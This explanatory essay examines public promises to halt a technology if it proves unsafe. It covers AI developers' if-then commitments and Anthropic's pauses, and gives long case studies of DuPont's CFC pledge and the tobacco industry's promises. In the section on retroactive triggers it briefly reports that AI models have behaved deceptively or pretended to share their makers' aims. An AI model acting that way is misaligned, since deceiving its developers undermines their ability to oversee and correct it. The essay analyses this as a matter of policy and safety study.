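# Promises to stop if a technology proves unsafe, and whether any has been honoured

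## What a conditional promise to stop says, and how to tell whether it was kept

A *conditional halt pledge*, as used here, is a public promise to stop an activity, or not to start it, if a stated safety condition is met. DuPont made one in 1975 about chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators that chemists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Cigarette makers, biologists and, since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence have made similar pledges. Whether anyone has honoured such a pledge when its condition was met depends on exactly what they promised, which is often less than a first reading suggests.

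Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quoted a very short conditional promise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had written in an essay that he believed it possible to build AI safely, and had added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This states a condition and a consequence, which is enough for a pledge. But Anthropic would judge for itself whether the condition was met, on evidence of its own choosing, and Amodei did not specify how much would stop or for how long. Earlier in the same sentence he had called a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

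### The parts of a pledge

The *trigger* is the condition that requires the halt. Some triggers are numerical. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, promised to halt further development if its models scored above 50 per cent on a public coding test before the company had tests for dangerous capabilities ready. METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models, quotes this promise in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve AI developers' policies. It also quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA on "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", wording that gives people outside NVIDIA no way to tell when a pause is required.

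A trigger also needs a standard of evidence that specifies how sure anyone must be and by what method. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise the AI version of these promises, considered a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Karnofsky assumed the novice had a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggested treating a chance of success above one in ten as the point of alarm. Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean producing and releasing the weapon. Developers instead use substitutes such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, far more often, questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the questions probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may not be able to either.

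The outcome in that uncertain case depends on the *burden of proof*, meaning whether someone must show danger before the activity stops or the promiser must show safety before it continues. Anthropic (2026) described such a case. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not support a strong argument that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. These results require action if the promiser must show safety, but not if others must show danger. Anthropic chose caution and added the stricter protections.

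The *decider* is the person or body with authority to declare that the trigger has been met. An imaginary weedkiller maker might make two promises.

> We will stop selling this product within thirty days if the national water laboratory finds more than 5 micrograms of it per litre in any public well. We will resume sales only after a full year of samples below that level.

> We will stop selling this product within thirty days if we are satisfied that any public well contains more than 5 micrograms of it per litre. We will resume sales only after a full year of samples below that level.

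The only change is who decides. The laboratory has no stake in the sales and can end them by publishing a number. If the company decides instead, its managers can ask for another sample, doubt the method, wait for a review and never become satisfied, all in good faith. The promise then no longer binds anyone, even though its limit, deadline and condition for resuming are as exact as before. AI developers mostly judge themselves. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, objected that under its current policy Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

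A pledge should also specify what stops and what permits a restart. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, says it will restrict a model's deployment if its protections against misuse fall short, and pause further development if its protections against theft fall short. Under Magic's promise, the halt ends when its tests are ready. If a promise has no end point, whoever made it can resume the next day and claim to have stopped, or else face a halt of unknown length, which makes the promise much harder to keep.

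A promise may also have an *escape clause*, which lets the promiser carry on even though the trigger has been met. AI developers usually want one in case a competitor does not stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed a demanding version. A developer could continue if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's shorter sample clause in the Carnegie paper requires only that some developer that has not made the commitments be close to building a more capable model.

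A company may not need an escape clause, because it can usually rewrite a policy it wrote itself. In a 2026 discussion of Anthropic's revised policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the online forum LessWrong, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, who had led the revision as an Anthropic employee, answered a related complaint by saying that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. That is reasonable, but it means that such a pledge binds a company only to the extent that revising it would be embarrassing.

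### When a promiser has kept a pledge

A promiser has honoured a conditional halt pledge when five things are true:

1. The promiser made the pledge in public beforehand.
2. Events met the trigger on the pledge's own terms.
3. The activity stopped.
4. Stopping cost the promiser something, such as sales, time or a lead over rivals.
5. The pledge was a cause of the stop.

The requirement that stopping involve a sacrifice rules out a company that gives up a product it was about to drop anyway. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer ahead of its rivals uses up its lead to work on safety, from "dropping out of the race", where it stops even though it will fall behind. Both are sacrifices, but a promise is much harder to keep if keeping it means falling behind. Causation is the hardest of the five requirements to establish, because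 a firm under pressure from regulators and customers might have stopped without a promise. The evidence is usually indirect, such as a stop that came before any law required it and whose scope matches the wording of the pledge.

Where one of the five fails, the outcome needs another name. "Kept late" means the promiser stopped because of the pledge, but well after events met the trigger. "Broken" means the promiser carried on regardless. A promiser who carries on under an escape clause has neither broken nor honoured the pledge. "Rewritten before it was tested" means the promiser removed or weakened the pledge before it fell due. Williams and Freund's account of how Anthropic, in February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause fits that description. "Never triggered" means the condition did not come true.

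Some halts happen without a prior pledge. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had real commercial consequences. Because Anthropic had not yet published any policy, the episode is some evidence about the company's character but is not evidence of whether pledges work.

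"Never triggered" is the most doubtful outcome, because a trigger that depends on a measurement cannot be met until someone makes that measurement. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, justified testing models at regular intervals as computing power grows on the grounds that a company might otherwise create dangerous capabilities without knowing it. Weak testing has much the same effect as none. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look incapable until a user finds a phrasing that gets round the refusal, so a serious tester first removes the refusals and gives the model the tools a determined attacker would have. METR's 2025 count found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve developers' policies. METR found no stated intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in two of those eight, Magic's and NVIDIA's, and no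 timetable for testing in NVIDIA's.

Even a careful tester may have reasons not to find a danger. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked certain capabilities, because finding those capabilities would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. He did not think the company's decisions had been unreasonable. Still, a claim that the condition for stopping was never met is credible only if there is a record of tests that took place on schedule and could have shown that it was met.

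### If-then commitments

In AI policy these promises are called *if-then commitments*. METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general account of them in September 2023, a week after Anthropic adopted a policy of this type. METR wanted each developer to state which observations would make further progress unsafe, which protections it relied on, how it would test, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check. Amodei presented the "if-then structure" to governments at a summit in Britain that November. In 2024 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with many colleagues, recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*, according to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. The same year, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write policies of this kind, known as *safety frameworks*. A safety framework links *capability thresholds*, levels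 of dangerous ability in a model, to *safeguards*, the measures that limit misuse, theft or unintended behaviour.

Under Karnofsky's formula, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place. If Y is not ready, the developer delays release or further development until it is. A developer that crosses a threshold with the required safeguards in place can therefore keep its promise without stopping. The promise requires a halt only when the model is found to be dangerous and the safeguards inadequate, and under a voluntary framework the developer normally makes both findings.

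The reasoning behind the formula is partly political, since people who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what should happen if a model turns out to be able to guide a novice in making a weapon. Someone who expects such a model soon expects the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come expects the commitment to require little more than some testing. METR aimed its 2023 proposal at both groups, including people who wanted a moratorium. The formula also helps companies plan, because a company that expects to reach a threshold in three years knows what it has to build by then.

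The standard objection is that a sceptic can make such a promise expecting never to have to keep it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company puts the chance of ever meeting a trigger at 2 per cent and the cost of the resulting halt at $1 billion. When it signs, the promise has an expected cost of $20 million, and the goodwill may be worth more than that. If the trigger is later met, the company faces the full $1 billion and has already had the benefit of the goodwill. If it decides on money alone, it will stop only if breaking its promise would cost more than $1 billion.

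Karnofsky largely accepts this. He warned in the Carnegie paper that voluntary commitments would not in the long run keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In 2026 he wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He added that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped that the commitments would push companies to build safeguards and give regulators practices to draw on.

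*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, discusses what triggers someone might have written in 2020. These might have included AI that behaves deceptively or only pretends to share its makers' aims, and models have since done or nearly done such things while development went on. This is weak evidence of broken promises, since nobody had made the promise and a developer can answer that it now understands the danger better. It does suggest that a threshold that seems alarming years in advance can seem ordinary by the time models reach it.

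How much a country or company gives up by keeping the promise also depends on what others do. Carlsmith gives a simplified example of two countries that could race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent; if the rival does, 60 per cent; if neither rushes, 10 per cent. If the rival is going to rush, you do better to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so you do better to hold back as well unless you value winning very highly. On these numbers, both sides would want to keep a promise to stop if the other side stops. Karnofsky doubts that today's companies are in that position, because he thinks some of those not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

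### Where a halt can fall in the making of an AI model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time, and developers build it in stages. The first and largest stage is *pretraining*, in which software running on thousands of specialised chips adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a large body of text and other data well. Later training makes the model useful. Much of it is *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer sets the model tasks and rewards success. Developers test for dangerous capabilities during and after training, and "red teams" try to defeat the safeguards. The company's staff may use the model first, and selected customers may get it before the general public.

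A *training halt* stops or postpones training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 until at least January. In the passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the purpose was to improve the security of the weights and alignment, the fit between the model's behaviour and human intentions. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial when American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. A *release hold* withholds a trained model from some or all users. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported one on the same day, covering the general release of new advanced models.

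These halts guard against different dangers. A release hold keeps customers from misusing a model, but the weights exist, thieves may copy them, and staff may already be working with the model. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model even internally, and one that cannot prevent theft should secure the weights as best it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improves. Stopping before pretraining gives the most protection, but the evidence is weakest then because the developer cannot yet test the model and has to extrapolate from earlier ones. By the time of release, the evidence is much better, but part of the danger has already arrived. After release, a developer can still withdraw a model it runs on its own machines, but not one whose weights it has published for anyone to download.

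## DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that do not burn and are not poisonous in ordinary use. DuPont testified in 2007 that refrigerator makers adopted them in the 1930s to replace more dangerous gases such as ammonia. By the early 1970s manufacturers also used them to cool cars, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts, but about half of the world's supply went into spray cans to propel products such as hair spray and deodorant. DuPont, which sold its CFCs as Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's dealings with regulators.

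The British scientist James Lovelock found in the early 1970s that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed an account of what would become of them. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the molecules down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair off and the chlorine is free again:

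Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Each round of the reaction returns the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer would lead to more cases. In 1974 this prediction rested on calculation. Nobody had observed the ozone layer thinning, and its natural variation would hide a small loss for years.

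### The wording of 1975

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). DuPont and other makers put $3 million to $5 million into research and asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont made its promise to stop alongside this request. A company spokesman warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

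DuPont made its promise in more than one form. In April 1975 Clark Coffman of DuPont's Freon division spoke against a proposed aerosol ban in Nevada. He told a legislative committee that DuPont would voluntarily withdraw the products if the studies showed them to be "deleterious to the ozone", and that the studies would be finished by the end of 1977 (Nevada Legislature, *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes*, 1975). On 30 June the company advertised its promise in the *New York Times*. DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if there was "reputable evidence" that some fluorocarbons "cause a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer" (quoted in Greenpeace, *Du Pont*, 1997).

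Coffman's condition for stopping was damage to ozone. The advertisement also required that the damage endanger people. This was not especially hard to show, because scientists already accepted that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer, and showing a hazard did not require finding a patient whom CFCs had made ill. The phrase "reputable evidence" caused far more trouble. DuPont did not specify an amount of ozone loss, a degree of certainty or a scientific body whose opinion would count, nor did it say whether a sound calculation was enough or somebody had to measure the loss. The company's position for the next thirteen years depended on this last question.

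The burden of proof lay with those who thought CFCs dangerous. In *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, a talk printed in the summer of 1976, DuPont scientist Richard Ward said the industry supported federal legislation that would require the government to find "probable harm" before it could restrict the products. DuPont did not say who would decide whether CFCs were dangerous, which left the decision with DuPont. Its management was hardly neutral. According to Greenpeace, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman, about two weeks after the advertisement, as calling the ozone theory "utter nonsense".

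### The evidence and DuPont's answers, 1976 to 1987

The first serious test of the promise came in September 1976, when the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed with Molina and Rowland that CFCs reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. It estimated that releases at the 1973 rate could eventually destroy up to 7 per cent of the ozone layer. *Time* reported that public health authorities expected this to give about 200 more Americans malignant melanoma each year and to increase other skin cancers. The Council was highly reputable, and on a natural reading of the advertisement, its findings were evidence of a health hazard.

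DuPont did not stop, and it had an argument for waiting. The Academy itself had advised postponing regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a university chronology. *Resources* pointed out in an article on the aerosol question that no instrument had detected a fall in global ozone. Ward had calculated that delaying action until 1978 would destroy at most an extra 0.5 per cent of the ozone layer, which would later recover. This was a fair case for waiting two years but a much weaker one for waiting twelve, since CFCs already in the atmosphere stay there for decades after production stops.

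Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, stopped using CFC propellants in its spray cans in June 1975, and Oregon banned the propellants the same month. Other consumer companies followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. A federal ban on CFC aerosols took effect in 1978. DuPont went on making CFCs for refrigeration, foam and solvents, and for aerosols abroad.

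In 1980, after the Academy had raised its forecast to 16 per cent, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend controls to the other uses. DuPont helped to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of makers and users, to oppose the proposal. The pressure then eased for reasons that had little to do with lobbying. The Academy cut its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent in reports of 1982 and 1983, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation.

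DuPont had been looking for substitutes since the mid-1970s, but it now nearly abandoned the search. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, puts its spending on the search in the late 1970s at $15 million, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts it at about $70 million. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that the substitutes cost more to make and could never compete while CFCs remained on sale. This was sound business reasoning, but a company that may have to stop making a product also has reason to keep a replacement ready. By shelving the work, DuPont made its promise more expensive to keep.

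The lower forecasts also depended on CFC production staying flat, and DuPont's representatives told scientists and officials that the market was mature. But output grew by roughly 7 per cent a year in the mid-1980s, according to Linden. In March 1986 the EPA confronted the industry with three independent studies of this growth, and DuPont officials insisted that they had not foreseen it. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed the company's assurances, later accused it of lying.

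In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. Models had predicted a slow decline over many decades. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or natural air movements were responsible. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran their own calculations with the higher production figures and found significant ozone loss in almost every case.

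That September DuPont changed its public position. It still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but it accepted that scientists could not yet say how fast emissions could safely grow, and it concluded that limiting them worldwide would be prudent. DuPont now treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason to restrain growth in production, though it still wanted proof of danger before restricting existing production. It also estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if governments or the market provided an incentive.

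Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in September 1987. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* described EPA rules to carry out the treaty, which would have cut American production to half its 1986 level by 1998. DuPont supported the treaty, though Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company had wanted twenty or thirty years to switch to substitutes. They also report that it preferred the treaty to the stricter domestic law that might otherwise have come.

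In the same month, an aircraft carrying instruments flew into the Antarctic ozone hole. Concentrations of chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times their normal level as ozone fell sharply, according to C&EN (1988), a chemists' magazine. Chlorine monoxide forms when a chlorine atom destroys ozone, so these readings were close to a direct observation of the reaction. A scientific conference confirmed the expedition's findings in November. After that, DuPont could no longer reasonably dispute that chlorine was destroying ozone in the atmosphere, though it could still argue that the destruction was confined to a remote and nearly uninhabited region.

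### Twenty days in March 1988

On 22 February 1988 Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont and challenged it to keep its promise. Heckert, by now chairman, answered on 4 March that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment to stop production if the use of CFCs posed a threat to health. But he refused to stop, writing that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change".

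In his letter, Heckert thus reaffirmed the pledge but asked for more than it had required. In 1975 the company had wanted reputable evidence of a hazard. Now it wanted a measurement of how much of an observed ozone loss was due to CFCs. The advertisement had neither called for that nor ruled it out.

Eleven days later, on 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. The loss was no longer confined to Antarctica. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Maxwell and Briscoe do not say whether Heckert knew what the panel would report when he signed his letter, but DuPont was better placed than any other producer to find out.

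Once the report was public, McFarland and Steed recommended ending almost all production, and senior management agreed in less than a week. Heckert recalled in his oral history, *Richard E. Heckert* (Heckert and Bohning, 1994), that the decision took three days. On 24 March he wrote to the senators again. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* quoted the new goal, "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the compounds, and noted that the letter gave no date. DuPont urged other producers to join it. The company's analysis found the Montreal treaty inadequate. Even if countries made the agreed cuts in half the time, the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century.

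DuPont was giving up a business with sales of $600 million a year and about a quarter of the world market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The business made up only around 2 per cent of the company's sales.

### The end of production

The announcement of March 1988 did not itself stop any production. DuPont's officials expected to need about five years to test substitutes for refrigeration and build the plants. Later that year the company set itself a deadline of 2000. In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and adopted the same deadline for a total phase-out. As measurements showed greater ozone loss, DuPont brought its own date forward to 1996 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Governments set slightly earlier deadlines, and the EPA moved the American one from 1 January 2000 to 31 December 1995.

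In March 1993 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs by the end of 1994, a year before the law required. It reversed this decision at the request of the Clinton administration, which feared a shortage of refrigerant for existing equipment. Roberts (1994) reported in *Du Pont to Continue Output of CFCs Until End of 1995* that the company could make up to 84 million pounds in the extra year. General production of CFCs for the American market therefore ended when the law required, more than seven years after DuPont had accepted the evidence and twenty after the advertisement. The treaty let developing countries keep using CFCs until 2010, and DuPont was still making reduced quantities in 1996.

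The extra year should not count against DuPont, because the government asked for it and millions of cars and refrigerators could not use any other coolant. But stopping on the earlier date would not have been much of a sacrifice. A company spokeswoman said DuPont had chosen that date because it expected customers to stop buying CFCs.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont has always said it acted because of the science. Dwight Bedsole, testifying for the company, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision in the week management made it. Heckert maintained that the company had insisted on hard evidence over speculation and had acted without hesitation once it had some. The dates partly support him. The main change between 4 and 24 March was in the evidence, and DuPont then went well beyond the treaty's 50 per cent cut. The head of the EPA did not call for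 a complete phase-out until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

The pledge may have had no effect, since a company can change its mind about the science without having promised anything. DuPont's officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them, and in his 1994 account of the decision Heckert credited the definitive study and the work on substitutes and did not mention the promise. But people in Washington generally thought the letter embarrassed a company proud of its environmental reputation. When DuPont's representatives toured the Senate to explain the new policy, they called on several senators but not on Stafford, who had instigated the letter. This may have been pique, which would suggest that the reminder of the pledge had bothered them.

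A less flattering account is that DuPont was only getting ahead of the law. As early as 1986, Steed and the director of the industry's Alliance believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. By March 1988, bills before Congress would have gone beyond the treaty, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's officials knew the panel's report would speed up regulation. A manager at ICI, the British rival, didn't think the announcement changed much, since it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear. The panel's report strengthened the case for regulation and the case for keeping the promise on the same day, so the timing of DuPont's decision doesn't show which of them moved the company.

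Maxwell and Briscoe put most weight on profit. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, because the aerosol ban had left American producers with idle plant and low prices. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and they were hard enough to make that only a few large companies could compete. But nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs were available. An international agreement to restrict CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. It would also limit foreign producers, sparing DuPont a repeat of the American aerosol ban, which had shifted business to its European rivals. On this view, the real decision came in 1986 and the events of March 1988 only hastened it. DuPont's spending on substitutes is consistent with this. It revived the research in 1986, and Falkner reports that it committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more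 than any competitor.

This argument explains a great deal, but not why DuPont changed its position within twenty days. If its commercial interest had already settled the matter, Heckert could have agreed to the senators' request on 4 March and taken the public credit then. The profits were also far from assured. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the main replacement for refrigeration was at least five years away, and that another promising compound, meant for cleaning electronics, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics firms later switched to water-based cleaning or did without, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. By 1988 DuPont's commercial position meant it could afford to give up CFCs, but the panel's report probably determined when it agreed to do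 so.

After March 1988, DuPont kept selling CFCs while it pressed for a phase-out that would bind every producer. This is the strongest evidence against the pledge as a cause, because a company acting on the words of the advertisement would have started to end its own production, whatever its competitors did. Heckert argued that one company's actions would make little difference without worldwide cooperation, and he had a point, since other companies produced three quarters of the supply. Food storage and much else also depended on CFCs. But in practice DuPont allowed itself to continue until substitutes were ready and its rivals had to stop too, conditions it had not mentioned in 1975.

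### Whether DuPont kept its promise

DuPont clearly satisfied two of the five requirements for honouring a pledge. It made the promise publicly beforehand, and the condition for stopping was met. It is less clear when that happened. If the Academy's calculations count as reputable evidence, the condition was met in 1976, and the flights of September 1987 make it difficult to argue for a date later than that autumn. DuPont did not accept that the condition had been met until March 1988, when ozone losses had been measured over the places where most of its customers lived.

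DuPont did stop making CFCs, unlike the cigarette makers, who had made a similar promise but kept selling cigarettes. DuPont gave up an established product sooner than it had wanted and took a real risk on the replacements, but the cost was bearable. In 1992 the company wrote that ending CFC production would have no meaningful effect on its financial results, and by then it had a new line of chemicals to sell.

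The case is weakest on causation. The pledge may well have helped to bring about the announcement, because Heckert had just confirmed in writing that DuPont would stop if CFCs threatened health, and he could not easily have sent the senators a second refusal after the panel reported. But the pledge did not determine when the factories stopped, which depended on substitutes, customers and finally the law. "Kept late" is the nearest verdict, though a generous one, because it gives the promise part of the credit for a decision that DuPont had strong commercial and political reasons to make anyway.

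## The cigarette makers' promise to stop selling a harmful product

DuPont announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs, after thirteen years of argument about the evidence. The American cigarette makers faced a stronger and earlier case against their product. In 1954 an officer of Philip Morris, the company behind Marlboro, promised that the company would close if it even suspected it was harming its customers, but it never closed.

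### The evidence and the advertisement of January 1954

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to the medical review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. That year, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill also compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other diseases. Nearly all men smoked at the time, but 27 of the men without cancer were non-smokers, compared with two of the men with lung cancer, who were also more likely to smoke heavily.

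A comparison of this kind shows that smoking and cancer go together. It can't rule out that some inherited trait inclines people both to smoke and to fall ill, though that became harder to believe as more studies agreed. In a 1953 experiment, the American researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the skin of mice, and many developed tumours.

That year a group of tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to devise a public relations plan, according to a judge's findings reported by CNN Money (2006). In a paper from the files of their publicists, Hill & Knowlton, someone wrote that the only problem was "confidence, and how to establish it". On 4 January 1954 the industry published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions* (2002)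 reports that it ran in 448 newspapers and reached about 43 million Americans.

The companies called the mouse experiments inconclusive and said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They described people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research, through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and to cooperate with public health officials. They did not promise to stop selling cigarettes if the research went against them.

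### What the executives promised

George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, made this promise in two speeches the same year. If the company had "any thought or knowledge" that it was selling a product harmful to consumers, he said, "we would stop business tomorrow".

As worded, this pledge is much stricter than DuPont's. DuPont required reputable evidence of harm, whereas Weissman required only that Philip Morris think its product harmful. He allowed no time for finding substitutes and made no exception for what competitors might do. The pledge's weakness was that only Philip Morris could know what it thought. It may also have seemed unlikely that the promise would ever have to be kept, since a lawyer for the industry later said that many industry officials in 1953 expected the claims about lung cancer to be proved false.

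Later versions of the promise were looser. In 1972 another vice-president, James Bowling, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "if our product is harmful, we'll stop making it", according to SourceWatch's profile *James Chandler Bowling*. By 1976 he was saying only that the company could eliminate a hazardous ingredient if anyone identified one in tobacco smoke, and that no one ever had. Under that promise, the company could expect to stay in business. Clarence Cook Little, scientific head of the industry's research committee, had given a similar answer on television in 1955.

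Helmut Wakeham, who ran research at Philip Morris, said in the British documentary *Death in the West* that the company would not be in the business if it as a whole believed cigarettes were really harmful. This set a much higher threshold than Weissman's "any thought", since the suspicion of one scientist, or even a whole laboratory, would no longer be enough. According to FAMRI's *Death in the West*, the documentary was broadcast once, in September 1976, to about 12 million viewers before a court order barred repeats.

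Bowling also presented the company's staying in business as a sign that it believed its product was safe: "We believe there is no connection, or we wouldn't be in the business." A smoker who trusted the promise could take Marlboro's continued sale as evidence that it was safe. A pledge to stop, used this way, helps sell the product until the promiser acts on it.

### How the companies kept the condition from being met

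The research committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, was supposed to find out whether smoking caused disease. The companies chose its scientific advisory board and appointed nobody known to favour the idea that smoking did. Little testified in a 1960 court case that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He refused to sponsor animal experiments, saying they were relevant only to animals. The committee did not fund studies of disease in human populations either, so its research had almost no way to show that cigarettes were dangerous.

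The council did fund real science, and the companies argued in court that they had fulfilled the pledges of the Frank Statement. But when researchers surveyed the council's grant holders in 1989, only one in six said their work had anything to do with the link between smoking and health. Most of the grant holders believed that smoking caused a wide range of diseases, yet the council never acknowledged this in its four decades.

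The industry also demanded proof that the existing evidence could not provide. Little wrote in 1957 that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" settled the charges. No scientist could ethically run the decisive experiment, which would assign people at random to smoke for decades. In a 1978 pamphlet, Philip Morris argued that scientists had not determined what causes cancer and that "cigarettes have never been proven unsafe". By this reasoning, a statistical link, however strong, proves nothing until someone explains how smoke makes a healthy cell cancerous. Doctors have rarely waited for such an explanation before acting. For example, ships' surgeons prevented scurvy with lemon juice long before anyone isolated vitamin C.

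Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobbying body, wrote in a 1972 memorandum that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The executives had promised to stop only if cigarettes were harmful, and they insisted that others prove it, so they could keep selling without breaking the promise as long as the question stayed open.

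The companies' scientists expressed much less doubt in private. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Reynolds signed the Frank Statement shortly afterwards. In 1957 Weissman told tobacco growers and dealers that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link. The next year a scientist from British American Tobacco reported after touring laboratories in the United States and Canada that, with one exception, the people he had met believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

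In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He added that much of the company's data remained unpublished because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent. In a 1963 letter, Reynolds told an elementary school teacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

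None of these internal papers came from Philip Morris, the company that had promised to close, so a Reynolds employee's opinion doesn't show what Philip Morris believed. Philip Morris's own files are more revealing from 1964, when the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Weissman dismissed the report as a "propaganda blast" in a confidential memo of 29 January, according to SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*, and he may have meant it. Three weeks later Wakeham wrote to his superiors that the industry "must come forward with evidence" that its products were not harmful, and should end its reticence about medical research. His proposal, which would have moved the burden of proof onto the companies, angered Paul Smith, Philip Morris's general counsel, as Mother Jones' *1964 The scientist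 and the lawyer* (1996) recounts.

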